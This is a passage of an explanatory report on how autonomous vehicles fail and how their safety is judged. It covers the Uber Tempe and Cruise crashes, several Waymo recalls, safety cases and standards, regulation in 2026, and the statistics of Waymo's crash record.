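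Another set of rules then prevented hard braking. The software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. Uber added this delay because it was worried about false alarms. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the software slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to make the impact less severe.

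Given the scene it perceived, the car did what its rules required, and the system reported no sensor or software failures. Uber and Volvo each ran a replay of the crash for the investigation. In Uber's replay, its September 2018 software labelled the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross and braked in time.

Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking during tests, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated the crash with this braking on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. In these simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

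Neither replay isolates one fault. Uber's newer software changed both the label and the forecast, and Volvo's simulation replaced the perception system as well as the braking rules. The recorded speeds do allow a rough estimate for the one-second delay. When it began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact:

| Change to the braking rules | Approximate result |
|---|---|
| None | Impact at 63 km/h |
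| No delay | Impact at 56 km/h |
| No delay, and braking builds up at 20 m/s³, Uber's limit after the crash | Impact at 40 km/h |
| Full braking of 9 m/s² at once | Stops in 21 metres, about the distance left |

The delay alone made little difference, because the limit on how quickly the car could increase its braking would have kept the braking weak anyway. Within its braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking just over two seconds before impact. By then, the perception system had been detecting an object for over three seconds, and a correct forecast could have prevented the crash.

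The Tempe crash therefore involved a perception error, at least two rule errors and a wrong assumption about others. No one has published a replay that corrects only the labels or only the code that discarded earlier positions, so it is not publicly known whether either correction alone would have been enough to prevent the crash.

Knowing the exact technical cause of a crash does not settle who was responsible. The NTSB also found that the operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The investigators criticised Uber for rarely checking its operators and for switching off Volvo's braking without fully replacing it.

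### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, found three perception errors: the car failed to detect where the pedestrian was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and miscalculated its own position. The car treated the crash as a side collision and pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

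Pulling over is a reasonable response to what the car perceived, which was another car clipping its side. This suggests a perception error. But one can also blame the rule, because it let the car move after a collision without establishing that nobody was underneath. If the rule had kept the car stationary until a person had looked at the camera images, it would have prevented the dragging despite all three errors, but it would also have left more cars standing in traffic after minor bumps.

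A perception contract, which specifies how much perception error a rule must tolerate, could settle whether a crash was caused by a "perception error" or a "rule error". The rule is at fault if the errors were within the contract's limits, and perception is at fault if they exceeded them. Without a contract, the answer depends on how much error the investigator thinks a rule should tolerate.

The public record does not establish which of the three errors was decisive. Exponent's report is public only in redacted form. Safety engineering practices were outside the scope of both that report and the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report on Cruise's dealings with regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar who studies automated driving, points out that General Motors was also Quinn Emanuel's client and that the firm's report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

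Even the basic facts depended on the company disclosing them. In a statement on the two reports, Cruise said California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had suspended its driverless permits partly over a meeting the morning after the crash. The DMV held that Cruise had not told it at the meeting that the car had moved forward and dragged the woman.

### Waymo's school-bus and barrier recalls

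A US company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the filing. These filings are the best public source on several failures of Waymo's driverless cars, but Waymo writes them itself. In three of the filings, the field "Description of the cause" is blank or marked "not reported", and the only explanation is in the description of the defect.

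NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why Waymo's cars, after stopping or slowing for school buses with flashing red lights, drove on before the lights went off. The software includes features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. These features caused no such problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the software sometimes wrongly determined that the car was in a priority vehicle's way, so the car moved off.

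In this case, an outsider can identify the cause of the failure with some confidence. The cars had detected the buses and begun to respond correctly. A wrong prediction then activated a requirement to get out of the way, which the software ranked above the requirement to wait for the bus. Waymo's fix reverses that ranking, much as a change to a rulebook would, although Waymo does not disclose whether either requirement is hand-written code or part of a learned model.

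The old ranking was wrong, but it did no harm while the predictions rarely activated it. A builder should therefore retest the rules whenever a component that supplies their inputs changes, even if the rules stay the same. Waymo's first known case was on 22 September. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October, and every affected car had the new software by 17 November. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, but no collisions.

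NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) leaves the cause of 16 collisions almost completely open. Waymo's vehicles hit gates, chains and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, and no one was injured. Waymo attributes the collisions to how its system detected the object or how it responded, which could describe nearly any perception error or rule error.

A thin chain could plausibly go undetected because few laser beams hit it, and a geometric check such as the one in Certified Control could also miss it. A closed gate is much easier to detect, so the 16 collisions may not have a common cause.

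### The freeway construction incidents

In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into construction zones on freeways. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs on 11 and 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

According to the filing, the Phoenix cars did not recognise the signs and entered the zones, which is a perception error about what the signs meant. For the Bay Area cars, it says the software may have wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. If a car recognised the zone and entered it to avoid something else, its rules were ranked wrongly, but no ranking could have helped a car that did not recognise the zone.

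Waymo addressed both faults with new software that recognized construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. It also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures. Every affected car had the update by 29 June. The changes were sensible, but because Waymo made them together, no one could tell from later driving which fault had mattered.

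KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that Waymo cars entered an active construction closure again in November. Three did so on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers hold back the vehicles behind them. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working.

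Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 20 November, the company announced two more recalls (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). They covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. One of the recalls still had no fix at the end of November.

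The June changes were not enough to prevent the new incidents, but it is unclear which of them failed. The DMV cited the danger to workers and the repeated incidents as its reasons, neither of which identifies a cause. Perhaps no rule covered the traffic break, since a car can keep a safe distance from every patrol car and still drive past officers who want it to stay back. It may also have been another failure to recognise what a scene means.

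Waymo's separate layer for checking paths did not keep the cars out of these zones. The company has not said publicly whether the layer approved the paths and, if so, whether the closures were in the scene the layer used. An outside investigator would need this information for the third step of the procedure.

### What a rule log explains

The Tempe record shows the value and limits of explicit rules. It contains the values from 1.2 seconds before impact, which were the label "bicycle", a predicted path in the car's lane and a decision to suppress braking. Anyone with the rule can confirm that the decision followed from the label and path. But the record does not include the reason the label was "bicycle" at 2.5 seconds before impact and "unknown" at 1.5.

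The NTSB explains the braking much better than the labels the system gave the woman. For the braking, its report gives the threshold, the length of the delay and Uber's reason for the delay. One passage attributes the failure to label her as a pedestrian to her crossing away from a crosswalk. Elsewhere, the report describes crosswalks as affecting only the predicted path, and notes that "object identification is a challenging task for any ADS" (automated driving system).

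Investigators can learn a little more by rerunning the perception network on altered data. If removing the bicycle from the recording makes the label settle on "pedestrian", the bicycle contributed to the error. But this test does not show why training produced a network with that weakness, or in what other scenes the network would fail.

The argument that a safety layer makes crashes much easier to investigate rests on a comparison with an unstructured model, whose log might contain only sensor data and a series of steering and braking commands. Developers could retrain that model on similar scenes, but they could not identify which decision was wrong or which requirement had changed. After the Tempe crash, Uber could change its system to stop suppressing braking and to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. Waymo could describe its school-bus remedy in one sentence.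 Engineers can test such changes by running the old and new rules on the same recorded scene.

In the opinion article *Self-driving cars aren't the challenge*, Horrocks (2026) sees the real difficulty as proving how such systems think, and he favours giving them explicit knowledge. Horrocks, a computer scientist at Oxford, has a commercial interest in that approach. He co-founded Oxford Semantic Technologies, which sells software that reasons with explicit facts and rules and was bought by Samsung in 2024. The Uber and Waymo repairs still support his argument, but only for faults in the rules.

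The opposing argument is that a clear log can make a car look safer than it is. If perception misses a van, the log contains no violation right up to the impact. Even a million checks without a violation show only that the car followed the rules in the scene it perceived. A logged gap of "60.5 metres" also looks like a measured fact, even when the true gap was 55 metres.

Investigators can also stop too early once they have classified a failure. Calling it a "perception error" identifies the component that failed, but the developers still have to find out why it failed and how often it will happen again. After the construction incidents, Waymo named two possible faults and changed the software for both, but had similar incidents within five months.

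Both arguments are right, but about different crashes. If a rule or an assumption was at fault, engineers can use the log to go directly to a repair they can test. The log is less useful when perception was at fault, because investigators don't have to search the planner and the brakes, but the repair is as uncertain as for any other neural network. The log therefore helps most when a car's crashes come mainly from bad decisions, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of their crashes have each cause.

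A builder can make the log less misleading by recording how much error each approval could tolerate. In the worked example, a measured gap of 60.5 metres passes the 58.2-metre check with 2.3 metres to spare. If the perception contract allows the gap to be overstated by 3 metres, that approval is unsafe to rely on even if the speed is measured exactly. If the entry reads "safe only if the gap is overstated by less than 2.3 metres", an investigator knows which assumption to test, and engineers can search for such entries before a crash happens.

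## Judging the evidence that a vehicle is safe

Before a car goes on the road, someone has to judge whether the conditions behind its safety proof will hold often enough. Developers usually present the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough in its operational design domain. The main claim might be that the car poses no unreasonable risk on the streets of one city. Smaller claims support it, and each needs its own evidence, such as a proof, a test result or an audit.

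### Combining a proof with tests

For a car with a proved following-distance rule, the argument might contain these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What a reviewer should check |
|---|---|---|
| The rule prevents crashes if its assumptions hold | Machine-checked proof | Which driving situations have no rule |
| The software applies the rule correctly | Code verification and a monitor in the car | Whether the car runs the code that was verified |
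| Perception stays within its error limits | Tests on labelled recordings | How many independent drives, and in what weather |
| The car brakes as hard as the rule assumes | Track tests and maintenance records | Worn tyres and wet descents |
| Other road users stay within the assumed limits | Recordings of traffic | Whether people drive the same way in this city |

The proof makes the first claim almost certain but is not evidence for the others. Suppose a company has tested its perception for 60,000 hours without a severe miss. Under the earlier motorway estimates, this record supports a claim of about one severe crash per 100,000 hours, and even a perfect proof of the rule cannot improve that figure.

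Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments, including one for a safety monitor in a system that contains a learned component. Another paper, *The missing link*, also presents a template, which connects claims about the whole vehicle to requirements for its perception.

Some assumptions go unchecked because no one is responsible for them. For example, the planning team may assume that perception never loses a vehicle for more than three frames in a row, while the perception team measures only the average miss rate. Both teams can do their work well and still leave the assumption untested. A reviewer should ask who is responsible for each assumption and which measurement would show that it had failed.

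### A safety case for a stop-sign detector

Stopping at a stop sign is an easy rule to write, but a car can follow it only if perception detects the sign. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the evidence for an illustrative sign detector on UK roads:

1. **Start with the vehicle.** A safety analysis sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles.
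2. **Set requirements for the detector.** It must detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. Another requirement limits false detections.
3. **Choose a score that testers can measure.** The detector's mean average precision, which combines misses, false detections and the accuracy of the boxes it draws, must be at least 0.90. This must hold in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and for damaged or partly hidden signs.
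4. **Collect data that cover those conditions.** Where there are too few real images of heavy rain, for example, developers add artificial ones.
5. **Test on separate images.** People who did not develop the detector choose them and include difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

A detector can meet the 95 per cent requirement and still miss some stop signs entirely. At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds and records 58 frames at ten frames a second. If the detector misses about three scattered frames per sign, it meets the requirement and the car stops every time. A detector that misses every frame of one sign in twenty also detects signs in 95 per cent of frames, but the car drives through the signs it misses. Hawkins notes that the system's designers can specify how many frames they need for each sign, and a builder should write the requirement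 that way.

The training images were taken in Germany with a different camera. In the example, the developers accept the camera because its resolution is identical and its performance comparable, and they remove signs that the UK does not use. The images still lack signs that only the UK uses. Most signs in them are also on the opposite side of the road from UK signs, because Germans drive on the right.

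The chosen detector reached the required score only up to a haze setting of 0.5, although the requirement includes high levels of fog. ISO/PAS 8800, the specification the example follows, requires developers to report such a limit to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. Those engineers must then keep the car out of thicker fog or find another way to detect the signs.

### What the standards ask of perception

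Four standards cover different parts of the problem:

| Standard | Subject | What it means for perception |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions | A broken camera or a software fault must not create an unreasonable risk |
| ISO 21448 | Poor performance without a malfunction | Developers must look for conditions in which a working detector fails |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Developers must justify the requirements, data, design and tests of learned components |
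| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | The argument must cover perception and machine learning, and the developer must keep checking it after release |

ISO 26262 was developed for conventional components. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) assessed each of the standard's software requirements and proposed adaptations for machine learning. The standard also lets developers classify a component as having no special safety role, in which case ordinary quality management is enough. Case studies in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) show that weaknesses in learned perception can create hazards even in components with this classification.

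ISO 21448 describes the chain of events from a triggering condition, such as heavy rain, to an injury. But it gives "minimal quantitative guidance", as Yu and colleagues put it, so developers must choose an acceptable crash rate themselves. Yu and colleagues used a rate based on US accidents. A rate based on German motorways, 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, would make their limits on missed vehicles about 4.5 times stricter.

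They also assume the planner adds negligible risk, on the grounds that engineers can verify planners thoroughly in simulation. That may be reasonable for a planner made of a few proved rules, but it would be wrong for a learned planner like UniAD's, whose choices probably caused some of its crashes.

ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on machine learning but, according to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, does not cover particular methods such as deep neural networks in detail. UL 4600, first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case should address and how an independent assessor should review it. None of the four standards sets a maximum rate of missed pedestrians or requires a car to have driving rules that have been proved. A company that follows all four may therefore still have to defend its own judgment of how good perception must be.

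### The Apollo assessment

*Safety of Perception Systems for Automated Driving: A Case Study on Apollo* (2023) assessed Apollo 7.0, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, against requirements of this kind. The assessment covered its use on a 3.4-kilometre stretch of the Dutch A270 highway.

The data the researchers released, *Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022), document each step. They described the road, listed the hazards and rated their risk. They then used fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes, to turn goals for the whole vehicle into goals for components. This produced 58 requirements, some for conventional software and some for machine learning. Finally, they searched Apollo's design for a decision that would meet each one.

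Apollo met 38 of the 58 requirements, but it failed most of those specific to machine learning. The assessment covered only the design, so Apollo might not meet even those 38 on the road. Baidu may also have met some of the other 20 in work it did not publish. The result is too old to describe today's robotaxis, but it shows that an overall score, here 66 per cent, can hide where the failures are.

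### Regulation in December 2026

The UN, EU, UK and US differ in who checks the evidence and when, but none of them requires formally proved driving rules:

| | Position in early December 2026 | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| UN | Regulation approved in June, not yet in force | Safety case, audits and monitoring after release |
| EU | Has its own rules for automated vehicles | Authorities approve a vehicle type before sale |
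| UK | Automated Vehicles Act passed in 2024, not yet fully in operation | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers |
| US | No federal framework for automated driving | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles; the regulator can investigate and order recalls |

The UN's vehicle standards forum approved its rules in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they would take effect in about a month, but this was too early for Regulation No. 185, which governs vehicle approvals. Countries have six months to object under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

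The forum also approved a parallel text, called a global technical regulation, for countries such as the US that do not approve vehicles before sale. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the January draft, quotes a requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", which is very close to the aim of RSS. But the draft doesn't turn the requirement into distances or accelerations, set numerical limits or require any particular technology. A company could include an RSS proof in its evidence or rely entirely on tests and simulations.

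This flexibility was deliberate. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulations rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks. The assessment therefore depends heavily on how well the reviewers understand the evidence. Guidance on interpreting the regulations was still a draft in mid-2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). China told the forum that its national version would contain more detailed provisions.

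The rules also require a recorder for safety-relevant data. A builder should make sure it stores the perceived scene that the safety layer used, because crash investigators will need that data.

The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that existing US standards assume a human driver and that NHTSA relies on investigations and recalls. The UN text does not automatically change US law. The proposed SELF DRIVE Act would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that the draft did not require companies to submit safety cases routinely, Smart Cities Dive reported. Without routine submission, a regulator might not read a safety case until after a crash.

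The House committee left the bill out of its transport package but included a safety-case requirement for automated trucks. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* judged in August that a law for passenger vehicles was unlikely in the current Congress, which ends in early January 2027. It also describes a three-year, $5 million consortium that NHTSA announced in July to develop performance standards. NHTSA says in *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) that it has begun work on its own performance requirements.

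### What Waymo's driving record shows

A driving record includes every perception error that led to a crash, whether or not anyone thought to test for it. On its safety page, Waymo compares 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 with human driving in the same areas:

| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |
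| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. They include crashes that were another driver's fault.

The injury sample, at 183 crashes, is large enough to rule out luck as the explanation, and the uncertainty due to chance puts the reduction between roughly 79 and 85 per cent. The choice of human benchmark affects the result more than chance does. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 per cent. The airbag figures show an 82 per cent reduction without any such adjustment, which supports the main finding.

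Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller but still large reduction. They studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The two studies cover different kinds of crashes and different periods, so their percentages need not match.

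Waymo's advantage was smallest in rear-end collisions. Its vehicles were in 88 rear-end crashes that caused injuries, compared with 169 expected, and these made up almost half of its total. Needless braking could contribute to these crashes, but the published counts do not show which vehicle struck the other or why the front one slowed down.

The benchmark is also the average driver, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The standard in the UN rules and UK law is a competent driver, who crashes less often. Waymo has compared its system with an attentive, sober driver in other research, but it says there are no good mileage figures for such drivers on real roads. An 82 per cent reduction could therefore be considerably overstated and still be an improvement on the average driver, but it does not settle whether the system meets the legal standard.

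### Deaths

The RSS paper estimates that human drivers have one fatal accident per 30 million miles, and it associates a rate a thousand times lower with 30 billion miles. Waymo has driven about nine times 30 million miles, which is less than 1 per cent of 30 billion. At 10 million miles a week, driving 30 billion miles would take 58 years.

Even the comparison with 30 million miles is less favourable than it looks, because that estimate of the death rate is high for the US, which has roughly one death per 80 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet that drove 271.3 million miles without a fatal crash would have shown only that its rate was below about one per 90 million miles, which would barely establish that it was better than the national average. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant one.

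The serious-injury figures, which include deaths, are encouraging, with about 3 crashes instead of 58. However, a car could prevent most serious injuries and still have a rare fault that kills people, such as failing to detect someone lying in the road. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its system in place of the human drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These tests cover crashes caused by human mistakes, but not new kinds of crash that only an automated car would cause.

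### New cities and new software

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was 90 per cent in San Francisco but 65 per cent in Los Angeles, so there is no single figure to apply to the next city. Small samples can also produce impressive percentages. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, but those drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles. A fleet no safer than them would have had no serious crashes about 15 per cent of the time.

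The insurance institute's study had the opposite result in Austin, where Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. The study's data ended in 2024, before Waymo opened its public service there, so the Austin figure is probably based on few miles of driving. Waymo's later data show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes in Austin. A company's early record in a new city can make its cars look safer or more dangerous than they are.

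The comparison covers only surface streets in cities with almost no snow, so it doesn't show how safe the cars are on freeways or in a northern winter. Quartz (2026) also notes that the cars drive on roads Waymo has already mapped.

Waymo also combines the records of all its software versions, and a new release starts with no record of its own. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, Waymo would need to drive about 15 million miles to have a better than 80 per cent chance of detecting the change statistically. For a doubling of serious crashes, which are much rarer, it would need about 900 million miles, over three times the distance it has driven so far. Some faults, such as driving past stopped school buses without causing a collision, would never appear in these figures.

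If the rules are unchanged, a proof about them still holds on the first day of a new release, but a retrained perception network needs new tests. Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough before it goes out, then uses the driving record to check that process.

Waymo's record is much better evidence than any published proof when the question is whether the company has reduced injuries on the streets where it operates. But the record reflects the whole service, including maps, remote assistance and decisions about where to drive, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the layer that checks the car's path. It also provides no evidence about another company's car that has a similar layer.

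### Questions for a claim of provable safety

1. What exactly does the proof cover, and which driving situations have no rule?
2. How accurate must perception be for the proof to hold, and does that requirement include missed objects?
3. How many independent drives support the claim that perception is accurate enough, and do they match the roads, weather and speeds where the car will operate?
4. Does the safety layer have its own perception, and what evidence shows that it does not miss the same objects as the driving model?
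5. Who is responsible for each remaining assumption, and what does the car do when one fails?
6. What has changed in the software, sensors or operating area since the tests?
7. How often does the safety layer brake needlessly, and how many crashes does that cause?
8. Who outside the company has examined the evidence, and could they publish their objections?
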